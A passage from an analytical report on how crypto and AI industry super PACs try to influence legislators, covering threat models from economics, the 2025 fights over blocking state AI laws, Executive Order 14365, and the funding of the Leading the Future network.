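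The network's overall record is also less impressive than its best-known victories suggest. Follow the Crypto's *Elections* lists 28 races in which crypto-focused committees spent at least $1 million to support or oppose a candidate. They got the result they wanted in 21, or 75 percent, compared with the 91 percent that Fairshake claimed for all its races. In one of the losses, they spent $4 million supporting Dan Helmer in a Democratic primary in Virginia. They spent only about $400,000 against Elizabeth Warren, the Senate's best-known critic of crypto, who won easily in Massachusetts.

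### Other explanations for the votes

Democrats who voted for the GENIUS Act could cite reasons other than the industry's spending. Many said they had won real changes. Mark Warner of Virginia told colleagues in March 2025 that he would not have supported the bill without amendments on money laundering, according to press reports collected by the Senate Republican Leader, who wanted to show that Democrats had liked the bill before they blocked it. In May a group of Democrats voted against advancing it, including Warner and Gallego, on whose election the industry had spent $10 million a few months earlier. White explained in *GENIUS Act stablecoin bill stalls in the Senate* that opposition had grown after a company linked to the Trump family issued its own stablecoin.

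Gallego and Slotkin are also poor examples of officials voting out of fear, because neither faces voters again until 2030. If anything besides their own views influenced their votes for the final bill, it was more likely gratitude or the hope of future help. Fairshake probably chose them partly because they were already sympathetic.

Ferguson et al. analyzed the whole GENIUS vote and found that the odds of a yes vote rose by 0.2 percent for every $1,000 a legislator had received from crypto interests. This implies about 22 percent higher odds for a legislator who had received $100,000 more than a colleague. A legislator's ideology and the wealth of their district also predicted votes. The study can't separate money that changes minds from money that goes to people who already agree. It also offers little evidence about threats, since a legislator who gives in to one may never receive industry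 money or have it spent against them.

Fairshake's money also did not guarantee passage of the second law, the CLARITY Act, which would settle how regulators treat most digital assets. In May 2026, every Republican on the Senate Banking Committee voted for it, and the Democrats opposed it nine to two. The bill was still short of 60 votes in July, when Fairshake held about $125 million. That reserve gave both parties an incentive to reach a deal and gave progressives another reason to resist, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

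The strongest case for the money's influence is that it may well have changed one Senate seat, replacing Brown with Moreno, who later co-sponsored the GENIUS Act. Republicans would have had a majority without Ohio, so the seat did not decide who controlled the Banking Committee. Fear probably moved some Democrats at the margin, but a friendly president, a Republican Senate and genuine supporters in both parties would explain most of what happened.

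### The iceberg model

Economists have a reason to expect threats to matter even where the record shows little spending. For decades they have asked why there is so little money in American politics, given what it supposedly buys. Chamon and Kaplan (2013) argue in *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* that a group can influence candidates by threatening to fund their opponents, and that it spends nothing if the threat succeeds. In their example, the sugar industry's committees contributed only $2.8 million over two years, though federal protection was worth more than $1 billion to the industry in 1998.

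In the model, two candidates compete for a seat and one interest group wants a favour from whoever wins. The group first announces how much it will give each candidate, depending on what both promise. The candidates then choose how far to support the group's policy. Voters dislike the policy, so supporting it loses votes, but campaign money wins some back. Chamon and Kaplan assume that candidates care only about winning, that they can commit to a position on this one issue, and that everyone knows the group will do what it announced.

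The arithmetic is easiest if support for the policy is measured by the campaign money needed to make up for the votes it loses. Suppose the law allows the group to give a candidate at most $10,000. If candidate A refuses to help, the group will give the full $10,000 to candidate B. A will therefore agree to anything that leaves her no worse off than that, which gives:

support from A = $10,000 + money given to A − money given to B

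The same formula holds for B with the letters reversed. If the group gives nothing to either candidate, each still offers support worth $10,000, only to stop the money from going to the other. If it gives $2,000 to A, A offers support worth $12,000 and B offers support worth $8,000. The group has then obtained support worth $20,000, but an observer sees only the $2,000 gift, which is the tip of the iceberg in the paper's title.

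Chamon and Kaplan derive three predictions from this. A group with a narrow interest should never fund both sides of the same race. It should give mainly to candidates who are almost sure to win, and rely on threats alone in close races. Tighter legal limits should weaken its influence by shrinking the threat. They checked the first two predictions against contributions to House candidates from 1984 to 1990, and both held. This supports the theory but doesn't prove it, since a group that simply wanted access to future officeholders would also back likely winners and have little reason to give to their opponents.

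In the sugar example, 11 committees each had at least $10,000 in reserve, so together they could threaten each House winner with $110,000. Across 435 seats, those threats total $48 million, 40 times what the committees actually gave to House candidates. The contribution limit does not apply to independent expenditures, so a super PAC's threat is limited only by the money it holds. It can use the same reserve to threaten every member of Congress at once, provided that few of them defy the threat.

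This also helps explain why Fairshake was reluctant to say where it would spend. In May 2026 it had $165 million and had named no targets, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). Republicans who had just voted for the industry's bill were furious because they wanted the money used against Brown, who was running again. But an uncommitted reserve lets the industry put pressure on both parties until the money is spent.

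In the model, no group ever has to carry out a threat, because every candidate knows the terms and gives way in time. But in 2024, Fairshake spent $50 million to defeat Porter and Brown. A natural explanation is that real politicians didn't know in advance whether a new group was serious, so the group had to show them. The model also has no second group willing to defend the candidates the first one threatens.

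### Silver or lead

*Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) studies a group that combines punishment with reward. The title means "silver or lead?" and refers to the choice between a bribe and a bullet that Colombian drug cartels offered judges. The model is also meant to cover much milder punishments, including lawsuits and negative advertising. Likewise, "bribe" here can mean any reward, including legal help with an election.

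An official earns a wage w. Doing the group a favour leaves the official worse off by c, perhaps through a bad conscience or the risk of exposure. The group offers a reward b for the favour and threatens a punishment p for refusing. The official compares w + b − c with w − p, and gives in if b is at least c − p. If c is 10, a group that can only offer a reward must offer 10, but one that can also threaten a punishment of 6 needs to offer only 4.

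In this model, threats make influence cheaper, so groups with less at stake find it worth trying. Some officials will not or cannot accept the group's offer, and the group punishes them, so attacks do happen. An official who faces such a group ends up worse off by p whether or not they give in. This makes public office less attractive, and able people stay out of it. Applied to AI, this would mean that some supporters of safety rules never run for office, and their absence would leave even less of a record than a bill that nobody introduced.

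Dal Bó and colleagues assume that the group makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and that the official believes the threat. They add that an attack through the media can backfire because it may suggest that the target is honest, but that it remains effective as long as the public does not know who is behind it. On that reasoning, an industry with a poor reputation should keep its name and its cause out of the advertisements, as the crypto industry did in Fairshake's.

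Both models also depend on the promise that officials who comply will be safe. Brown's second campaign casts some doubt on that promise. By 2025 he had softened his tone and promised to keep an open mind about crypto, yet a conservative pro-crypto super PAC and its sister group still put $8 million into opposing him, according to the Washington Examiner's *Crypto PACs still targeting Sherrod Brown even after he softened criticism*. Brown won in 2026 anyway. Officials have less reason to give way if doing so doesn't protect them. Attacks can also make lasting enemies. Noosphere's *The Crypto Industry's Big Election Spending Highlights Political Risk of Super PACs* (2026) argued that a Democratic House would be far less likely to help an industry that had spent millions to defeat Democrats.

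### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from data. An official values keeping their seat at 100 and backing an AI safety bill at 5. They think there is a 0.3 probability that a super PAC will target them if they back it. The expected cost of backing the bill is then:

probability of being targeted × fall in the chance of winning × value of the seat

If an attack would cut the official's chance of winning by 0.10, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.10 × 100 = 3. That is less than 5, so the official backs the bill. If the attack would cut it by 0.20, the expected loss is 6 and the official drops the bill. The threshold is a little under 0.17. Nobody has spent anything when the official decides, and nobody needs to if the official drops the bill.

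| Situation | Probability of being targeted | Fall in chance of winning | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild attack | 0.3 | 0.10 | 3 | Backs the bill |
| Severe attack | 0.3 | 0.20 | 6 | Drops it |
| Severe attack, with backlash | 0.3 | 0.075 | 2.25 | Backs the bill |
| Severe attack, with counter-spending | 0.3 | 0.10 | 3 | Backs the bill |
| Severe attack, twice as many supporters | 0.15 | 0.20 | 3 | Backs the bill |
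| Severe attack, certain to come | 1.0 | 0.20 | 20 | Drops it |

Backlash lowers the average damage. Under the third row's assumptions, the attack works as planned half the time and cuts the official's chance of winning by 0.20. The other half of the time, voters learn who is paying and the official's chance rises by 0.05. The average loss is 0.075, which is too small to deter the official. It therefore matters a great deal whether voters can recognise the source of an advertisement.

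Counter-spending can defend an official against attack, as in the table, where it halves the damage, or it can reward the official for backing the bill. If a group that favours safety rules has a 0.4 probability of stepping in, and its help would raise the chance of winning by 0.05, the prospect of that help is worth 2 to the official. Backing the bill is then worth 7, more than the expected loss of 6. Brad Carson, who founded a network of this kind, told NOTUS that he wanted candidates to stop fearing that "the Death Star is gonna show up at your doorstep." The promise of help has to be as believable as the threat, and, as with the threat, the group may not have to spend anything if it works.

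A limited budget changes the calculation most, because it makes officials' choices depend on one another. Suppose the super PAC can afford three serious attacks. If ten officials back the bill and it picks among them at random, each has a 0.3 probability of being targeted. If twenty back it, the probability falls to 0.15 and the expected loss from a severe attack falls to 3. With these numbers, each supporter does better to stay if there are more than twelve and to leave if there are fewer. The same officials with the same views could therefore all support the bill or all abandon it, depending on what they expect each other to do. This gives a super PAC with a limited budget good reason to act early, while a bill still has few supporters.

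The spender also has good reason to target the bill's author rather than pick at random. If an attack on the author is certain, the author's expected loss is 20, so only an author who values the bill at more than 20 will carry on. Public threats of this kind should therefore discourage legislators from leading on an issue more than from voting yes.

### How far spending moves votes

The worked example depends heavily on how much damage an attack does, and the research on this is less alarming than the reputation of super PACs. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who also ran the experiment on donors' access to congressional offices, collected 49 field experiments, nine of them their own, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018). In each, a campaign contacted some randomly chosen voters and not others, and researchers compared how the two groups voted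 or said they would vote. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the average effect on the choice of candidate in a general election was zero.

They found two exceptions. Contact long before election day changed opinions at first, but the effect faded before people voted. Campaigns also had some success when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign made an unusual effort to find voters who might object to them. In primaries and votes on ballot measures, by contrast, contact did change people's choices, though the evidence on primaries comes from far fewer experiments. Most of the 49 experiments tested doorstep conversations, phone calls and letters, whereas super PACs spend most of their money on advertising.

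In *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (2022), John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw studied general elections from 2000 to 2018 for president, Senate, House, governor, state attorney general and state treasurer. They followed the same counties over time to see whether votes shifted with the balance of advertising. They also compared neighbouring counties on either side of the boundary between two television markets, where the voters are similar but see different advertisements. They found that advertising wins votes, mainly by persuading people rather than by getting a party's own supporters to turn out. The effect was small in presidential races and much larger further down the ballot, where voters know less about the candidates.

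These two studies conflict less than they appear to, because a large advantage in television advertising over many weeks can have an effect even if a single visit or letter has none that an experiment can detect. Together they suggest that money has the most effect where voters know least about the candidates, which is in primaries and contests for lower office. State legislators and first-time candidates for Congress fit that description better than a three-term senator like Brown.

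Before *Citizens United*, about half the states banned independent spending by corporations in their own elections. The ruling ended those bans in 2010. *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), by Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams, compared state house elections in these states with elections in states that had never had a ban, before and after the ruling. It found that the ruling raised a Republican candidate's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points on average, and by 10 or more in several states. The worked example also uses the chance of winning, so this result can be put into it directly. If an official has a 0.3 probability of being targeted, and being targeted lowers the chance of winning by 0.04, the expected loss is only 1.2.

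However, that average includes many safe seats, and it reflects spending by all corporations and unions, not a concentrated attack by one group. The states that had banned corporate spending may also have been moving towards the Republicans for other reasons. The study shows that unlimited independent spending can change who wins, but not what $10 million would do in a particular legislator's race.

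A small effect on votes changes the chance of winning much more in a close race than in a lopsided one. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the final margin between the candidates differs from the forecast with a standard deviation of 5 points. An attack that reduces an official's margin by 2 points in an even race lowers their chance of winning from 50 percent to about 34 percent. For an official with a 15-point lead, the same attack lowers it by about a third of one percentage point. Most members of Congress have a safe lead in November, though not necessarily in a primary.

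### Why officials may fear money more than the research warrants

Officials decide based on what they believe an attack would do, which is hard for them to check. Nobody can know how the Ohio election would have gone without the $40 million. Senators can see that Brown crossed the industry and lost, and that the industry took the credit. Warren's easy victory suggested the opposite, but it attracted much less attention. A group can also make its spending look more decisive by joining races that its side is already winning, as Fairshake's insiders said it did. The threat still works on an official who puts the harm from an attack at 0.20 when it is really 0.05.

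Officials' advisers may not correct the error, because campaign consultants often earn their living from advertising and are unlikely to tell a client that it makes little difference. The average effects in academic studies are only limited reassurance, since most of the experiments tested nothing close to a sudden $10 million campaign in one primary, so an official who fears the worst case isn't necessarily misreading the evidence.

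Even if an attack fails, the official has to spend months on the telephone raising money to answer it, in limited contributions from individual donors. Someone who values their time, their reputation or their family's peace would want to avoid such an attack even if they expected to win. None of the studies of votes measure this burden.

Finally, officials often lose little by giving way. In the worked example, the official drops the bill because it was worth only 5. Few voters chose their senator based on crypto in 2024, so a member who quietly changed position on it risked little with voters. A threat of the same size would have much less effect on abortion or taxes, where retreating would bring an attack from the other side.

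## The failed attempts to block state AI laws, May to December 2025

In 2025 the technology industry twice asked Congress to block states from enforcing AI laws and lost both times. No AI super PAC existed when the House took up the first request in May, so that fight is a useful test of what lobbying could win without an electoral threat. By the second attempt, in November, investors and executives had announced a super PAC network with more than $100 million.

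### A ban inside a budget bill

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee published the first proposal on Sunday 11 May, according to IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*. It was part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and would have barred states for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" or automated decision systems. The ban covered both existing and new laws, including rules on hiring, housing and government benefits. Public Citizen counted at least 200 state laws that it would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Few of them were AI safety rules, since California did not adopt SB 53 until that September, but the ban would have made any such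 law unenforceable from the start.

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill because such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, not the usual 60 votes, so they could pass it without Democratic support. However, the Byrd Rule bars provisions in these bills that are mainly about something other than the budget. After the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, had to recast the moratorium as a budget provision.

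Cruz first proposed cutting off states that regulated AI from BEAD, a $42 billion federal broadband programme, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In late June he revised the text, calling the measure a "temporary pause", and said that states would now risk losing only money from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the revised text complied with the Byrd Rule.

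Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee read the text differently. A committee document argued that the Commerce Department could take back broadband money already promised to a state and attach the AI condition when awarding it again. If so, the whole $42.45 billion was at risk. According to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025), the broadband condition backfired because opponents could warn states that they might lose money for rural internet as well as their AI laws.

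### Supporters and opponents

Microsoft, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz treated the moratorium as a top priority, according to Accounting Today's *Senate strips AI provision from tax bill*. Other advocates included the investors Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, the Consumer Technology Association, the Meta-backed American Edge Project, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defence company Anduril. The White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported it, as did the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Trump never endorsed it publicly. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, said he had texted the president advising him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*.

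The opposition was larger and much more mixed. It included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Democratic side of the Senate Commerce Committee. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee put the number of attorneys general at 37. More than 260 state legislators also objected, calling the measure "reckless", according to Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Other opponents included the conservative Heritage Foundation, the liberal Center for American Progress, labour unions, songwriters, and parents whose children had died after harm online.

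Supporters' best argument was that complying with fifty sets of state rules would be expensive, especially for small companies, which can't spread legal costs over as many customers as Google can. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Cruz at a hearing in May that it was very difficult to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Senator Bernie Moreno, whom the crypto industry had helped to elect, argued on constitutional grounds that regulating trade between states is a job for Congress.

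Supporters of blocking state AI laws often cited more than 1,000 AI bills in state legislatures, but most bills never become law. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* put the number of state AI laws in force at nearly 100. Many state AI laws, such as those on deepfakes, would not require a developer to build a different model for each state. Eric Lucero, a Republican state lawmaker in Minnesota, noted that other industries already cope with rules that vary from place to place. Conflicting state rules were therefore more a predicted problem than an existing one in 2025, though such predictions can come true quickly once large states start to legislate.

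Opponents mostly answered that Congress was offering nothing in exchange. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the moratorium would halt protections "all without any federal replacement." Null, an expert at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told StateScoop that he might have accepted preemption with a substantive federal standard, but not with only a promise that Congress would act later. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (2025) pointed out that because the moratorium applied to existing laws, Congress could also have waited to see which state rules caused trouble and overridden those. Supporters' only good answer was that companies would bear the costs in the meantime.

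### A compromise that lasted a day

Blackburn was the moratorium's most outspoken Republican critic in the Senate. Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry in Nashville and had passed the ELVIS Act, which bars people from using AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. She had also spent years working on the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill. On Sunday 29 June she and Cruz announced a deal to cut the moratorium from ten years to five and exempt some state laws, including those on child safety and those protecting a person's name, image or voice.

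But states could enforce the listed laws only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That evening, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium* that a court could easily find the ELVIS Act's burden disproportionate, because the act is aimed almost entirely at AI systems and AI companies would bear nearly all of its cost. On their reading, the deal would probably not have protected the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who supported the moratorium, disagreed and thought the new wording made those laws safer. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* also defended the deal, arguing that consumer protection, civil rights and other general laws would stay in force.

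A coalition of more than 130 organisations made the same objection as Arnold and Bullock in a letter to senators. IAPP's *A view from DC* traces Blackburn's change of mind to that letter and says she withdrew her support when Cruz refused to remove the clause. Late on Monday she joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, in an amendment to strike the whole provision. Blackburn said the provision "could allow Big Tech to continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives."

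The reversal did her some harm with colleagues. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios in *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) that it had stalled whatever momentum her child safety bill still had, because she had walked away from a deal with the chairman of the committee handling the bill. This was a penalty for crossing a powerful senator and had nothing to do with campaign money.

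### Why 99 to 1 overstates the opposition

The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 after 4 a.m. on 1 July. Even Cruz voted to strike his own provision. The one dissenter, Thom Tillis of North Carolina, opposed Trump's wider bill and had announced his retirement two days earlier. According to Mowshowitz, Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle, so his vote may not reflect his views on AI.

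Hours earlier the result had looked close. Republicans held 53 seats and an amendment fails on a tie, so even if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to strike the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to join them. After Blackburn left the deal, a reporter quoted by Mowshowitz counted three likely Republican opponents, which would have left the amendment one vote short. Davis replied that there were more than three and that Republican support for the moratorium was collapsing.

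Cruz evidently concluded that he had lost. He suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have recorded no names, but she asked for a roll call, according to Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025). In remarks reported in *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, he conceded that many senators did not want to have to vote on the moratorium at all. Chilson later described the near-unanimous result as a way for everyone to save face. The roll call therefore doesn't distinguish senators who really opposed the moratorium from those who saw no point in going on record for it when it was sure to fail. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* reported that a handful of Republicans openly opposed it.

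A small group was enough because the margins were thin. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia had said she would vote against the entire bill if the moratorium stayed in it. If the House had divided as it did in May, one member changing sides would have defeated the president's main piece of legislation, so she could make a credible threat without spending any money.

### The defence bill

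In July the administration's AI Action Plan proposed withholding broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws. On 17 November, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders were looking at adding preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so legislators often attach unrelated measures to it.

This time Trump gave his public support, writing the next day, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill." Sacks and Scalise led the effort, with New York and California as its main targets, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz argued for a federal standard that would override state rules. Some drafts now included narrow federal standards, which partly answered the complaint that nothing would replace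 the state laws.

Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, called putting preemption in the defence bill a "poison pill". The bill needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so Democrats had much more power over it than over the budget bill. *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reported that members of both armed services committees also resisted. Several Republican governors remained opposed. On 2 December Scalise said the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption. The bill became law that month without preemption but with many other AI provisions (Kraus, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, 2026).

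The second attempt to pass the moratorium went worse than the first, even though the president openly backed it and the new super PAC network was by then in place. In June the moratorium had passed one chamber and come within a vote or two of surviving in the other, but in December it never reached a vote. This is good evidence that the threat of the network's spending had little influence on Congress in late 2025. It is weaker evidence of how the threat would affect a more vulnerable official a year later, because the network had not yet defeated anyone and many of those who blocked the measure were Democrats or senior Republicans who had little to fear from a primary.

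### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December Trump signed an executive order aimed at the same state laws. The order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States with laws on that list would lose access, as far as federal law allows, to BEAD money left over for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies were to examine whether they could deny grants to states that pass such laws, or require states to promise not to enforce them while receiving the money.

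Parts of the order directly concern AI safety rules. The commerce secretary's list had to include any law that might compel developers "to disclose or report information" in a way that violates the First Amendment. That could include laws requiring safety plans and incident reports. The order also required the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would override conflicting state laws.

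However, an order only instructs federal agencies. It can't override state law the way the moratorium would have, so a state law stays in force until a court blocks it. The task force has to persuade judges, case by case, that a state law interferes unconstitutionally with interstate commerce or conflicts with an existing federal rule. That is difficult when Congress has passed no general AI law for a state law to conflict with. Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

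The funding condition is also vulnerable because an agency can attach only the conditions that Congress permits, and the Senate had voted in July to remove a very similar one. The order reflects these limits by applying only "consistent with applicable law" and directing the president's advisers to draft a statute that would preempt state AI laws. A later president could also revoke the order without Congress's approval.

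An order can still put pressure on states, because a governor who signs a safety bill now has to consider a federal lawsuit and the possible loss of grants, whatever a super PAC does. In May 2026, Colorado replaced its algorithmic discrimination law with a weaker one before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against the original from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. This federal pressure began only a few months after the super PACs appeared, so a state official who backed away from AI rules in 2026 could have been responding to either.

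The White House also seems to have learned from the moratorium's defeat in the summer. The statute proposed in the order would exempt state laws on child safety, data centres and state governments' own use of AI, but not AI safety rules. Child safety groups had done much to defeat the moratorium, and the exemption for child safety laws gives them less reason to oppose another one.

### Why the lobbying lost

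The moratorium failed even though the industry had money, access and the support of Cruz, the Senate committee chairman with the most say over technology. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" among Republicans made the difference. Steve Bannon's radio audience and parents whose teenagers had died could both follow an argument about whether technology companies should escape state law. Senators who voted for the moratorium would have had to defend that vote at home, and Cruz's remark about colleagues who would rather not vote suggests that several didn't want to.

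In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, Piper (June 2026) drew a similar contrast with crypto. She argued that Fairshake succeeded because most voters paid no attention to crypto, whereas Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI. The moratorium fight only partly fits her argument. Mowshowitz, who worries mainly about catastrophic risk, observed that opponents of the moratorium had hardly mentioned that risk. They were defending children, musicians and the authority of state governments. Their victory kept state safety laws possible, but it doesn't show that the same groups would support a legislator who sponsors one.

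The 17 governors were also protecting their own power, which is not at stake when a state legislature considers a safety bill. Newsom had vetoed one such bill less than a year earlier. The industry was also trying to pass a measure in Congress, so its opponents needed to block it at only one stage. In state capitols the industry usually wants to stop a bill, so it has that advantage. A threat that makes a few state legislators hesitate could succeed there, even though the same companies had faced 40 attorneys general and lost a roll-call vote in Washington.

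### Whether the defeat pushed the industry into elections

Leading the Future, the super PAC network, announced its launch on 25 August 2025, eight weeks after the Senate vote, and may have been a response to it. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) says the "sole mission" of this network and others like it is to pass preemption and ban state protections. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the moratorium (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), and the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were now the network's main backers. Lonsdale also supported both the moratorium and the network. The network's leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, said that a "vast force" wanted to "erect a patchwork of regulation", repeating the most common complaint of the moratorium's supporters.

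But the plan seems to predate the defeat. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had been "involved in initial conversations earlier in the year" about promoting industry-friendly policies, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics*. The quote gives no month, but a reporter writing in late August would be unlikely to describe July as "earlier in the year". The founders would also have had to work fast to raise more than $100 million in commitments and hire two senior strategists within eight weeks if they had started from nothing. And they already had a model in Fairshake, where Andreessen Horowitz had been one of the largest donors and Vlasto the spokesman.

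The launch announcement, reprinted in Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), gives economic growth, national security and competition with China as the reasons for the network. It doesn't mention the moratorium, but this is weak evidence that the moratorium's defeat wasn't also a reason, since a group that wants to look powerful has no reason to mention a 99 to 1 loss at its launch.

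The defeat is more likely to have influenced where the network spent its money than whether the network was formed. Its announcement named New York, California, Illinois and Ohio as the first states where it would work. If Congress had barred states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, money spent opposing the legislators who write them would have been largely wasted. By October the network's advocacy arm, Build American AI, was also preparing to spend at least $10 million on advertising for federal rules, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025), and appeared ready to target politicians who wanted to regulate AI in the states.

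## The super PACs formed in 2025 and the money raised to counter them

Leading the Future's two leaders come from opposite parties. Zac Moffatt's consulting firm, Targeted Victory, works for Republican committees and much of the party's leadership in Congress. Josh Vlasto, the former Fairshake spokesman, was press secretary to Democratic senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York governor Andrew Cuomo. The two said in their launch announcement in Georgia CEO that the network would support friendly candidates and oppose unfriendly ones in both primaries and general elections. Within months, supporters of AI safety rules had set up a rival network to protect officials Leading the Future might attack.

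### Donors and committees

The announcement named Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Ron Conway, Joe Lonsdale and the AI company Perplexity as supporters. Nearly all the money came from Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans, although the network describes itself as a coalition of the AI industry. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database of political spending, shows that the investment firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and again in February 2026. The Brockmans gave $12.5 million each in September 2025. Conway, who had broken with Fairshake over its support for Bernie Moreno, gave $500,000. No other donor it lists gave more than $250,000.

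The lead committee, which shares the network's name, raises the money and passes most of it to two others. Think Big advertises in Democratic races and American Mission in Republican ones. Koltai (2026) reported in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* that by November 2026 the lead committee had paid out about $52 million, including $20 million each to Think Big and American Mission. It also sent $3 million to a state committee, American Mission Florida, early in the year, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. A fourth federal committee, Building the Future, began advertising in mid-October for candidates who support data centres.

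The network's nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns on policy and doesn't have to name its donors. Besides buying advertisements, it recruited social media influencers and gave them sample messages about competition with China, according to WIRED (2026). One message ended, "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" Influencers don't always disclose who is paying them, so some followers probably took the messages for the influencers' own opinions.

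### Promises, receipts and spending

Published totals for the network differ by tens of millions of dollars because some count pledges and others count money received. In the table below, the network's own totals come from its launch announcement, CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) and Axios. The amounts received come from Citation Needed, The Texas Tribune and Axios.

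| Date | Total announced by the network | Gifts received by the lead committee |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | more than $100 million committed | $25 million |
| End of 2025 | $125 million raised | just over $50 million |
| April 2026 | more than $140 million raised | about $75 million |

Late in the campaign, the lead committee's receipts still stood at $75.1 million. Koltai attributes a figure of $125 million to the committee's federal filings, but this is hard to reconcile with its cash. If the committee had received $125 million and paid out $52 million, it would have $73 million left. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Intercept, gives the whole network only $34 million in cash in its latest reports, which fits receipts of about $75 million.

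The remaining $65 million or so announced in April could be pledges that donors had not yet paid, or money for Build American AI or state committees, since the announced total covered affiliated groups. The public can't tell which. An official who has read only the headlines may therefore overestimate how much the network can spend on a race, and the network loses nothing by announcing the larger figure.

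By mid-July 2026 the network had spent even less, $23.5 million, on congressional races, according to OpenSecrets figures reported by WYSU. This counts only what its committees spent to support or oppose candidates. Adding the lead committee's transfers would count the same dollars twice.

Citation Needed later put the spending at $37.6 million across 50 races. Half of it supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. The remaining $8.2 million opposed Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act. The network had threatened a whole class of politicians, but Bores was the only one it attacked in a congressional race.

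### The Delaware companies

Most of this spending went through two new companies in Delaware. By late October, Think Big had paid $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, according to the Intercept's analysis. The payments covered services including advertising production, media placement and consulting.

Federal law requires a committee to report whom it pays and for what. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that two companies paid by the super PACs Think Big and American Mission were shells that concealed the real suppliers. The center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* says that Think Big had by then sent 96.8 percent of its payments to one company and American Mission 94.4 percent to the other. Both companies were formed on the same day,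 a few weeks before the super PACs began spending millions on advertising. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) says that the companies' official addresses are mail centres.

Leading the Future has said its practices are legal. As of late October, the FEC had not ruled on the complaint because it lacked a quorum.

The complaint concerns the network's suppliers and does not allege that the super PACs hid their donors. The Campaign Legal Center suggests that some consultants may not want clients to know that they work against AI regulation, or for a network that helps both parties. If so, the arrangement may help the network hire people who would otherwise refuse. Officials still know which committee is buying the advertisements, so the arrangement doesn't make the network any less threatening to them.

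### Meta's super PACs

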